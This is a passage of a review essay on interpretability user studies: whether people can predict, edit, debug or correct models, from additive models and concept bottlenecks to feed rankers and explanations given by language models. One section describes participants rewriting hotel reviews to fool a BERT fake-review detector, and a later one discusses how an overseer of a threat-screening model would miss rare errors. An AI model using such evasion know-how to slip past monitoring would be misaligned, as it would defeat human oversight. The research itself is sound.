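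This explains some of the disagreement between studies. Lumadjeng and colleagues surveyed 36 people, most of them finance professionals or AI researchers, about models that predict loan defaults and fraud. They asked how a given condition affected the prediction, and people got between 92% and 100% of answers right for each form of model.

One of those forms was a formula that multiplies seven inputs together after raising them to powers such as 1.92 and −1.77. Few people could calculate its output in their heads, but participants didn't need to. The sign of each power shows whether the input pushes towards default (positive) or away from it (negative). The high scores are therefore compatible with the 64% that Slack and colleagues found for an easier formula, because participants in that study had to work out the formula's output.

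Another form was a sentence that predicts default from seven conditions, such as high interest received from the borrower and low total payments. Readers can easily see what each condition does, but not what to predict for a borrower who meets four of the seven, or what counts as high.

The forms also differed in how well they predicted defaults. Lumadjeng and colleagues used a measure on which a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.10 on the loan data. The original formula, with 42 inputs, scored 0.886. Cutting it to seven inputs barely changed the score, but the seven-condition sentence scored 0.642 and the scorecard 0.329. The scorecard did so poorly because it reduces each amount to a yes or no, so a payment just below the cut-off counts the same as no payment. The cut-offs were the middle values in the data, and better ones might improve the scorecard's result.

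The participants didn't see these scores. When asked which form they would use in practice, the finance professionals chose the sentence 57% of the time, and the AI researchers chose the scorecard or tally 72% of the time. Neither group often chose the seven-input formula, which was by far the most accurate of the four on loans.

### Differences between readers

Averages can also hide large differences between people. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) studied which properties of an explanation help with which task. Participants saw lists of weights for the measurements of imaginary aliens. Some lists were as faithful to the model as possible. Others were sparse (most weights were set to zero), changed as little as possible from one alien to the next, or both. After ten practice cases with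 the correct answers, each person answered 30 questions. Of the 287 people recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left about ten in each group.

Nofshin and colleagues had first run the experiment on simulated users, each a small decision tree. The simulations produced 17 predictions about which lists would work better. One was that people who had to predict the model's output under time pressure would do best with sparse lists, since these need less arithmetic. Across all participants, only 7 of the 17 predictions held, and none of those were about time pressure. Among the top-scoring half of each group, 13 held, and sparse lists beat the most faithful ones under time pressure.

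In one of the prediction tasks, the participants fell into two clusters, one with nearly all 30 answers right and the other with about 15, as expected from guessing. Nofshin and colleagues conclude that only some people found a way to use the explanation. Sparse lists may therefore mainly help people who already know how to use them. But the researchers picked the top half using scores from the same test, and leaving out the weaker half of such small groups can make the differences between the groups look more consistent than they are. It would be fairer to sort people by an earlier test and then compare the lists.

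### A tree whose inputs have no meaning

In all these studies except the one with lettered inputs, people could attach a word to each input. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) tested a decision tree whose inputs had no names. They had trained a neural network to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man and then fitted the tree to its moves. The tree's inputs were sixteen numbers that part of the network had computed from the screen. A reader could not tell whether "feature 13" had to do with a ghost, a wall or something else, but she could still compare it with a threshold and follow the branch.

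Fifty people each answered four questions about which move the tree would choose. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method keeps the tree understandable to people, but they present the answers only as charts, without an overall accuracy figure, and had no comparison group. It is also unclear how the questions fit the tree. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but the worked example for the same tree uses features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds of about 20 or less.

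Even perfect scores would have shown only that people can follow a path through the tree. Because the inputs are unnamed, a reader could correctly trace the path to a move without noticing that the move leads straight into a ghost. The printed tree also stops after three levels to keep it readable, but the full tree is the one that played about as well as the network.

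## Can people change or debug a model whose workings they can see?

A person can correct a model by overriding a single output, as some people did with the overpriced apartments, by changing the input until the output changes, or by changing the model itself so that it treats every later case differently. None of these requires predicting the model's outputs in general, so someone who predicts them poorly might still be able to correct the model well.

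### Editing hotel reviews

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested both prediction and editing. Their 173 participants worked with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People classify only about 60% of these reviews correctly, so participants couldn't do well by relying on their own judgment of the reviews. One of the models, which was right 88% of the time, was a linear classifier that gives each word a weight towards "genuine" or "fake" and adds up the weights.

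For each review, participants first guessed the classifier's answer. They then saw the answer and the classifier's confidence in it, and had three minutes to lower that confidence by rewriting the review. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but not the reviewer's experience of the hotel. The confidence figure updated as they typed. One group also saw highlights showing the words' weights, while a control group didn't. After every two practice reviews, both groups did a test review without highlights.

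The highlights barely improved people's guesses. People who had seen them guessed 54.5% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.1% in the control group and 50% expected from random guessing. The highlights helped much more with editing. People who could see them while editing lowered the classifier's confidence by 21.3 points on average, compared with 8.0 in the control group, and reversed its answer for 37% of reviews, compared with 8%.

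Much of this advantage disappeared on the test reviews, which had no highlights. The reductions there were 8.9 and 5.9 points, and both groups reversed about 15% of the answers. Arora and colleagues describe the remaining three-point difference as statistically significant, but their range for it, −0.2 to 6.0 points, includes zero.

The comparison puts prediction at a slight disadvantage, because participants always guessed before the highlights appeared and had to rely on what they remembered from earlier reviews. But editing also takes less knowledge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "my" and "family" each add 0.4 towards "fake" and the rest of a review adds 0.5 towards "genuine". The classifier answers "fake" by a margin of 0.3. A reader needs a rough idea of what all the words add up to in order to predict that answer, but she can reverse it knowing only that "my family" counts towards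 "fake", because deleting those two words moves the total 0.8 towards "genuine" whatever the other words add.

### Fooling a complex model with a simple list

Other groups did the same tasks with BERT, an early language model from Google that Arora and colleagues had adapted to detect fake reviews. BERT has too many parameters for anyone to read, so the researchers trained a linear classifier to imitate it, using BERT's answers to about 13,700 hotel reviews. The classifier gave the same answer as BERT 88% of the time.

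One group saw highlights based on the imitation's weights. Another group saw the same highlights and a list of the 40 words with the largest weights, 20 for each answer. Two more groups saw highlights from standard methods that explain one review at a time. One of these groups had highlights from LIME, which Hase and Bansal had also tested. The other had highlights from integrated gradients, which measures how BERT's output changes as the review's words gradually replace a blank text.

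| Help during practice | Guesses right | Confidence lowered during practice | Confidence lowered on test reviews | Answers reversed on test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 10.7 points | 9.2 points | 12% |
| LIME | 56% | 10.2 points | 6.1 points | 8% |
| Integrated gradients | 57% | 16.5 points | 10.4 points | 14% |
| Imitation's weights | 61% | 22.6 points | 14.9 points | 21% |
| Imitation's weights and word list | 56% | 29.9 points | 23.6 points | 32% |

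Only the group with the word list did clearly better than the control group on the test reviews. They could no longer see the list, but they still used its words in nearly a fifth of their edits. People can probably learn part of a 40-word list, and the list applies to every review, whereas each set of LIME weights describes BERT's behaviour only for one review and close variations of it.

The same people guessed BERT's answers no better than the control group. They had learned how some words shift BERT's prediction, but not how all the words in a review combine to produce it. That was enough to fool the model, especially with a confidence figure on screen showing whether each change was working. It would not have been enough to judge whether BERT should rely on those words, and the experiment did not change BERT itself.

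### Data scientists and the 38-year-olds

People debugging a model often have no such figure to guide them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Six had an additive model with a curve for each input, like those in the bike-rental studies. The other five had a more complex model with charts from SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

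The researchers had planted several faults in the data. For a tenth of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, which is a common way to fill in missing values. With so many high earners listed as 38, the model's predictions jumped at that age. The researchers asked the 11 people directly about age and income and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success, but only 4 showed any. One person with the additive model saw that 38 had the strongest positive effect on income and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

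Only one person noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. On average, participants caught 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were interested in, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. For each chart they asked about, fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant. The researchers showed some participants charts with swapped input names, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model but were not significantly less willing to deploy it. With the additive model, people read the charts more accurately than with SHAP and were more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong.

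A pre-registered follow-up suggests that such charts can make people worse at examining a model. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about the same census data and a model trained on it. People without interpretability tools had to find or write much of the code they needed. They spent about 20 minutes on the questions and got 59% right. People with charts of an additive model spent about 4 minutes and got 44% right, and those with an interactive dashboard for it got 41%. Guessing would have scored 40%, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct.

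The test may have been harder on people with charts, because the researchers based one wrong option in each question on an obvious misreading of the charts. But people without charts also read more documentation and wrote more of their own code, which fits the researchers' explanation that people with charts settled for the first answer that seemed good enough.

### Faults that nobody has mentioned

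The jump at age 38 was visible on a chart, but explanations of neural networks that classify images show only part of what the model does. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied such networks in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They looked at spurious cues, which go along with the right answer in the training images but have no real connection to it. For example, if only the X-rays of the youngest children have a certain hospital's tag, a network may learn to estimate a child's age from the tag instead of the bones.

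In their experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend networks that recognise dog breeds. Some of the networks relied on a spurious cue. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Within each group, some people saw no explanations and the rest saw one of three kinds: heat maps of the important pixels, the training images that most influenced an answer, or scores for how much an answer depended on a named concept.

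Among people who had not been warned, the median rating for the faulty networks was 4 without explanations and 3 with any kind of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the networks. Among people who had been warned, only those with concept scores rejected the networks, with a median rating of 2.

Concept scores can only confirm a suspicion, because someone has to think of a concept before testing for it. Heat maps don't require a prior suspicion, but they can raise false alarms. In separate tests without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps often highlighted a hospital tag even when the network did not use it.

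*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanation methods using a computed score and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective at revealing unknown cues. But such a score can only show that an explanation contains a clue, not whether people will notice it. In the census study, most people overlooked a clue that was on the screen. Searches for faults planted in language models raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

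### Redrawing the curves

Some experts have found faults in additive models and repaired them by hand. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program for redrawing a model's curves. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it, make it rise or fall steadily, or set it to zero. The program shows how the edit affects the model's accuracy and what kinds of people it affects most, and it keeps a history so the user can undo changes.

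Additive models suit this kind of repair because each curve makes a separate contribution:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(asthma) + …

If an editor raises the age curve by 0.2 for patients over 100, those patients' scores rise by 0.2 and nobody else's score changes. In a neural network, changing one weight can affect the outputs for many unrelated cases.

The team included two physicians, who used the program on models for pneumonia and sepsis. The pneumonia model, which rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, also gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people thirty years younger. The physicians feared that a hospital using the model would deny these patients care, so the team raised their predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000 patients, this edit affected 28 people and made the model wrong about two more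 of them. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. The team then smoothed out a sudden rise in risk between the ages of 86 and 87, and set the effect of asthma to zero.

In the children's sepsis model, predicted risk dipped slightly between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that the dip came from doctors delaying treatment while they waited to see whether a fever would respond to medicine, and flattened it so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk.

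Accuracy on past records is a poor way to judge these edits. The asthma pattern was real in the data, so removing it may make the model less accurate on those records, even though it makes the model safer for deciding whom to treat. A proper test would track patients' outcomes. Wang and colleagues planned such a study of the sepsis model at a large hospital, but their 2022 evaluation covers only the program's usability.

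In that evaluation, seven data scientists who already worked with additive models spent about an hour editing a model of loan repayment. They rated the program 6.1 out of 7 on average for ease of use, and all gave it 7 for enjoyment. The researchers supplied a list of suggested edits, so the sessions don't show whether the data scientists would have found the faults unaided.

The seven data scientists also disagreed about what counted as a fault. The model gave people with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than people with slightly more. Five thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one because they thought people shouldn't be penalized for having no debt.

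Even a curve that looks plainly wrong may reflect the training method and reveal little about the world. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that different training methods can produce additive models that are equally accurate but have different or even contradictory curves. An editor who looks for a medical cause for a dip in a curve could therefore be trying to explain something that another method would not have produced.

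### Correcting a model's description of a case

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes another kind of model that people can correct. A neural network turns a picture into a list of concepts, such as whether a bird has a striped chest. A second part, often a linear formula, works out the species from the list alone. If the network misses the stripes, a user can mark them as present without understanding the network, and the second part recalculates the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) also mentions a less direct method, editing the picture until the network detects the concept.

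These corrections work well when a computer makes them. The 2020 experiments used an oracle, a program that looks up the true value of any concept. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), an automatic adjustment based on the true concepts raised accuracy on bird pictures from 76.5% to 83.2%, although it made about a tenth of the previously right answers wrong. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports gains of 12 to 14 points on difficult classes from adding one concept to a written description of each picture. But the researchers took that concept from the correct class, which a real user would not know.

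People have had less success. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten pictures of skin conditions each. A model that was right about seven of the ten gave a second opinion, and the clinicians could adjust its concepts with sliders. Seven clinicians made 93 adjustments in total, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. The adjustments mostly made the list of concepts more accurate without improving the diagnoses. Furby and colleagues think the model relied on different concepts from the ones the clinicians considered important.

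The clinicians who made adjustments were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made none. With so few people, the study could have missed a useful effect. A second study, of 104 people playing Blackjack with a model's advice, also found no significant gain in accuracy from adjusting the concepts.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. It used six concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds.

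| What people had | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

The model alone would have scored 80% on either task, so the best groups only slightly outperformed it. Being able to change the concepts added almost nothing on average, partly because about a third of the people who could change them never did.

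Participants who changed concepts mostly chose sensible ones. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. They also judged 88% of sparrows correctly when they changed something, compared with 79% when they didn't. With the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, and their changes didn't improve accuracy. Whether an email tries to create time pressure is more a matter of opinion than whether a bird has stripes. The researchers had also picked sparrow pictures in which all six concepts were clearly visible.

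When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never changed a concept, the rest judged 86% of sparrows correctly, significantly more than the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. The people who changed concepts may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion made no difference with the emails. But care might matter more with an unfamiliar bird than with an email, so a fairer test would require everyone in one group to check the concepts.

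Even a successful correction normally applies to only one case. If the network misses the stripes on the next sparrow, the user has to mark them again. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) proposes a memory that lets the model reuse corrections in later cases. This would come closer to repairing the model, but a user's mistakes could also spread to other cases.

### What made correction possible

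The physicians and many of the data scientists looked at the same kind of curve, but the physicians questioned a jump at age 87, while most of the data scientists in the first census study didn't question one at 38. Expertise can't fully explain the difference, since anyone can see that it is odd for income to jump at 38 and then drop back. The physicians were deliberately looking for patterns that made no sense, and they discussed each curve with machine-learning researchers. Adebayo and colleagues' warning was also meant to make people look for faults, but it worked only when they also had a tool for testing their suspicion.

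It also mattered how much the part people could change affected the output. Redrawing a curve in an additive model always changes the scores of the patients it covers, but the clinicians' sliders often had too little effect to change a diagnosis, even when the clinicians' corrections were right.

The hotel-review participants succeeded with very little knowledge because their goal was to lower the model's confidence, and they could try a word and immediately see the confidence fall. Someone repairing a medical model wants better decisions about patients, but the program can only show her how the edited model performs on old records. In the asthma case, the model would have performed better on those records with the fault left in place.

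## Why are some simple models unpredictable and some complex ones predictable?

Size alone doesn't explain how well people can predict a model. Many people who could see the two-input apartment formula still misjudged its output, yet almost anyone could predict how a good image classifier with millions of parameters would label a clear photograph of a dog. Psychologists have found several mental limits that help explain why people misjudge small models. A recent experiment on social media feeds suggests when people can predict large models.

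### Variables that people must consider together

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* describes a version of this task about buying cakes. If people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and prefer them more strongly when the cakes are chocolate than when they are carrot, then freshness and flavour interact. If this difference between chocolate and carrot is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, three variables interact, and a reader who ignores the icing will misread the pattern.

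People became slower and less accurate when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four. With five, they did no better than guessing. Halford and colleagues concluded that a person can relate at most about four variables at once. *The Magical Mystery Four* gives a similar figure for working memory, which holds three to five meaningful items in young adults.

This limit applies only when a person can't deal with the variables separately. In the eight-input apartment formula, each input contributes its own amount regardless of the others, so a reader can add them one at a time. Her difficulty must come from something else, such as the arithmetic or the information overload that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected.

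The lender's tree has only four questions, but the effect of a lower debt depends on the answers to the other three. A reader can follow the tree for one applicant a question at a time, but has to consider all four together to work out which applicants a lower debt would help. *An alternative to the black box* cites the four-variable limit as the reason for allowing only three variables below a tree's first question. This restriction is stricter than necessary for tracing single cases, but sensible for readers who need to understand the whole tree.

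A 2005 announcement from the University of Queensland, where Halford worked, warned that an overloaded worker "may revert to a simplified version of the task" and make the wrong decision. The risk is greatest under time pressure or when circumstances combine in unusual ways. Simplifying may therefore work well in most cases but fail in unusual ones.

### Recognising what an explanation mentions

People can also make mistakes before they combine anything. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a neural network that sorts photographs by type of scene, and explained its answers with weights on things in the picture. One explanation for "bedroom" had 37 weights, including +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky.

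Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk and showed each person ten photographs. Most participants ticked the concepts they could see, and the screen added up the weights for four possible scenes. A comparison group saw example photographs of each scene instead. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct ticks would lead to the network's answer, so recognising every concept would have scored 100%. Guessing would have scored 25%.

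| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Time per photograph | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 17 seconds | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 28 seconds | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 46 seconds | 64% |
| Example photographs | – | 12 seconds | 60% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the network's answer was the scene with the highest total, based on what the person had ticked. The computer did the arithmetic, so arithmetic can't explain the errors. People missed things in the photographs, and they missed a larger share when they had more to look for.

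Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, whereas existing methods use hundreds or more than a thousand. But predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8, so the recommendation rests mainly on people's preferences. When they could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The small advantage over example photographs could be due to chance, because each group had only about thirty people.

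### Staying close to the first answer

Anchoring may have kept people close to the bad apartment prices, and it may also affect predictions about language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions along with the answers from GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. The volunteers then predicted GPT-4's answers to related questions.

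When the second question only changed a word such as "all" to "some", the volunteers were right 82% of the time. When it overturned an assumption in the first question, for example by replacing a king of France with a president, they were right only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Repeating GPT-4's first answer could produce this pattern, and the volunteers' written reasons show that many did so. Hong and Roth measured this habit directly only in language models doing the same task, so how common it is in people is unknown.

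Predicting that a model will repeat its first answer is sensible when two questions are nearly the same. The prediction fails when a small change in wording changes the model's answer, and investigators often most want to know about those cases.

### Overestimating one's own understanding

People can compensate for such limits if they notice them. Halford's participants became less confident as the problems got harder. But people tend to overestimate how well they understand machines and other mechanisms, a bias called the illusion of explanatory depth.

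Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated the illusion in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

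One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works and wants to know how to connect a phone, not how short-range radio works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another cause, that people feel they already know whatever they could easily look up.

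A transparent model could encourage both mistakes, since its user can operate it and look up any weight. This is speculative, but it would fit the finding that data scientists missed most of the faults planted in the census data and still rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7. The illusion may explain why people stop checking before they find out whether they can predict the model, though it doesn't make their predictions wrong.

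### Predicting how a feed ranks posts

If people's limits were all that mattered, models with billions of parameters would be hopeless to predict. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that what matters is how simple the model's behaviour seems to the person, however complicated the computation behind it. They propose that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions:

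- It is available, meaning that the idea behind it comes readily to mind in that setting. Users of social media think of likes much sooner than of commas.
- It is compact, meaning that a person can treat its behaviour as one idea. Likes, views and retweets can merge into "engagement", just as a chess expert sees a familiar arrangement of pieces as a single pattern.
- It is aligned, meaning that a person who applies the idea gets the same results as the algorithm. (This has nothing to do with whether an AI system shares human values.)

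All three depend on the audience. A classifier that tells crows from ravens may be predictable to a birdwatcher but hard for most other people to predict.

Popowski and colleagues tested the theory in a pre-registered experiment with 1,250 Americans and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter. About fifty people worked with each algorithm, without being told its rule. They first saw a feed with six posts that the algorithm ranked very high and six that it ranked very low, and could add more. They then practised on ten pairs of new posts, learning each time which one the algorithm ranked higher. Finally, they predicted the order of thirty more pairs without feedback, earning ten cents for each correct answer beyond the fifteen expected from guessing.

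The researchers decided in advance which conditions each algorithm met. These are five of the 25:

| What the algorithm ranks by | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing quality, as rated by GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of first-person pronouns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of likes, with some posts swapped at random | Yes | Yes | No |

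On average, people predicted 85% of pairs correctly for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the other twenty. Assuming they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it about 70% of the time for the first group and 8% for the second. Even the least predictable of the five had a score of 79.6%, compared with 61.6% for the most predictable of the twenty.

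People predicted the writing rating more accurately than the pronoun count, even though the pronoun count is far simpler to compute. Counting words such as "I" and "my" takes a few lines of code, but people who saw posts ranked this way predicted the order correctly no more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o rates writing by a process that nobody could follow by hand, yet people predicted its ranking correctly at least 79.6% of the time.

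### Finding the rule and applying it

Most failures came from not finding the rule. People who described it completely then predicted 97.5% of pairs correctly, while those whose idea of the rule was entirely wrong got 55%. For the five predictable algorithms, 61% of participants described the rule completely or nearly so, compared with fewer than 1% for the other twenty.

People who couldn't find the rule tended to fall back on familiar ideas. When the ranking had nothing to do with engagement, 44% still thought likes, replies or similar counts affected it. More than fifty people described adding features to their first idea after a practice question contradicted it. One began with the time of posting and ended with a mixture of time, replies, retweets and likes, but had no definite way to combine them. Such a theory is hard to disprove because some version of it can fit almost any result.

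The experiment therefore tests something different from the studies of transparent models. Its participants had to work out what a black box did. Popowski and colleagues note that a pronoun count is easy to apply once someone realises what it is, so explaining it in one sentence would probably have made it one of the most predictable algorithms in the study. The apartment buyers could already see the whole rule, and their difficulty was in applying it.

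Popowski and colleagues cite the apartment experiments as evidence that revealing how a model works can make it harder to predict. That was true of the eight-input formula, but the two-input formula was easier to predict when people could see it. The two-input result fits the theory better, because that formula is more compact.

### How well the theory survives its test

The gap between 85% and 54% is too large to be chance, but there are several reasons to doubt that the three conditions explain all of it.

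Popowski and colleagues sorted the algorithms using their own judgement, and another team might have sorted some of them differently. They called writing quality available because good grammar and longer descriptions stand out, and they called a ranking by how much a post mentions time unavailable because nobody expects it. They suggest ways to measure the conditions, such as asking people to list plausible rules for a feed and counting how often people include the true one, but they didn't use these measures in the experiment.

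An earlier version of the study partly contradicted the theory. The researchers had classed an algorithm that ranked posts by likes divided by views as not compact, but people predicted its rankings significantly better than chance. The researchers found that many participants had succeeded by using unrelated ideas that happened to give similar rankings. In a follow-up, they chose posts for which those ideas no longer worked, and people's accuracy fell. They then left this algorithm out of the final experiment, partly because a ratio of two numbers was a borderline case.

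Similar coincidences could have helped the theory in the final experiment. Putting the less toxic post first would have matched the writing-quality ranking on 85% of pairs, and relatively few people in that group described the rule completely, so many of them may have been predicting rudeness. The researchers scored only the predictions, so these people would still count as successes, but the result is weaker evidence that people understood how a language model judges writing.

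Part of the theory is also nearly true by definition. If "aligned" means that a person applying the right idea gets the same results as the algorithm, then anyone who has that idea will predict the algorithm's results. The experiment adds evidence about when people find the idea after seeing a few examples.

Finally, every pair in the test had one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, so participants compared very good writing with very bad writing. They would probably have done worse with two average posts, especially on subjective qualities. People couldn't detect a pronoun count even when the two posts differed greatly, which makes the failures more striking.

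### Ordinary behaviour and rare failures

People predict an accurate classifier's output by doing its task themselves. To guess what a dog detector will do with a photograph, they look for a dog. This works when the detector is right, but it doesn't help them predict when the detector will be wrong.

Suppose a language model screens messages for threats and makes a mistake on one message in 10,000. An overseer who predicts that it will flag threats and pass everything else will be right 99.99% of the time, but she will miss every mistake, and the mistakes are what she wanted to foresee. To avoid this problem, Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of cases that the model got right and cases that it got wrong.

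Predictability helps an overseer to some extent, because if she has a clear idea of what the model should do, she can recognise a failure when she sees one. In the feed that ranked by likes with random swaps, someone who had worked out the main rule could notice an unpopular post near the top, but still couldn't say in advance which posts would be out of place. If failures are rare, she may never see one. If she checked 1,000 of the screened messages at random, she would have about a 90% chance of finding no mistakes.

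Popowski and colleagues leave error detection out of their theory. They think detecting errors often requires knowing how a model works inside, and they say the theory would need to be extended to cover it.

### Judging a language model by a few answers

A general-purpose language model has no single task, so people usually try it on a few questions and then decide what else to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of these judgments. A participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of test, on subjects from law to arithmetic.

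People didn't revise their expectations for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, and they tended to revise more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. These habits would be reasonable if language models had the same pattern of strengths as people, but they often don't. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly worked out which position one player held after a series of swaps in a soccer team, then got a nearly identical question about a teammate wrong. People who had seen the first answer had become more confident that Llama-2 would get the second question right.

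Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations with the real answers of eight models. This required estimates for many more pairs than people had judged, so the researchers trained BERT to imitate people's judgements. They scored each estimate as follows, where belief is the estimated probability that the answer is right:

- score = belief, if the answer is right
- score = α × (1 − belief), if the answer is wrong

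They then divided the total by the highest possible score. With a larger α, mistakes lower the score more. With α = 1, right and wrong answers count equally, which suits someone who would use a model whenever it is more likely than not to be right. GPT-4 scored highest on this setting, at 0.569, and Alpaca lowest, at 0.466. With α = 99, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure the model is right, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, and Alpaca scored 0.392.

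Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident, because people see a better model give more right answers and then expect too much of it elsewhere. But at the strict setting (α = 99), the difference between models is very small. The score there depends almost entirely on how confident people were about answers that turned out to be wrong, and the figures imply an average confidence of a little over 60% for all eight models. The better models therefore brought no improvement on this measure, but they didn't make matters much worse. The confidence figures also rely on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, and the models are now old.

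Newer models may be easier to predict in at least one respect. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a statistical model fitted to a language model's decisions in some settings could predict its decisions in others. For less capable models, accuracy dropped significantly when the setting changed. More capable models were more consistent, so the statistical model needed less information about each new setting. The same consistency might help people predict a model's decisions, but the test didn't include human predictors.

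### Asking the model to explain itself

A language model can also give reasons for its answers, and a user may use them to predict what it will do next. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether that works. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered no.

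To measure this on a larger scale, Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation. People then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. The researchers called the result precision:

precision = follow-up questions where the implied answer matches the model's ÷ follow-up questions where the explanation implies an answer

Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions for both GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, where guessing would give 50%. It was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations. Training a model to give explanations people like might therefore make its explanations more convincing without making them a better guide to its behaviour.

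Without a comparison, though, the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because people might have predicted many of the same answers from the questions alone. Later studies, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), therefore use Hase and Bansal's control, in which people make a prediction before they see the explanation.

Hong and Roth tested whether GPT-4's explanations helped 28 volunteers predict its answer to a second question. The explanations raised the share of correct predictions from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped when they stated a principle that also settled the second question, but at other times they led people away from a correct prediction. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in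 more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred what GPT-4 would say about police officers.

The most favourable results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why, and then judge a real patient who differs in one or two respects. Five other language models predicted the second judgement, with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

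gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

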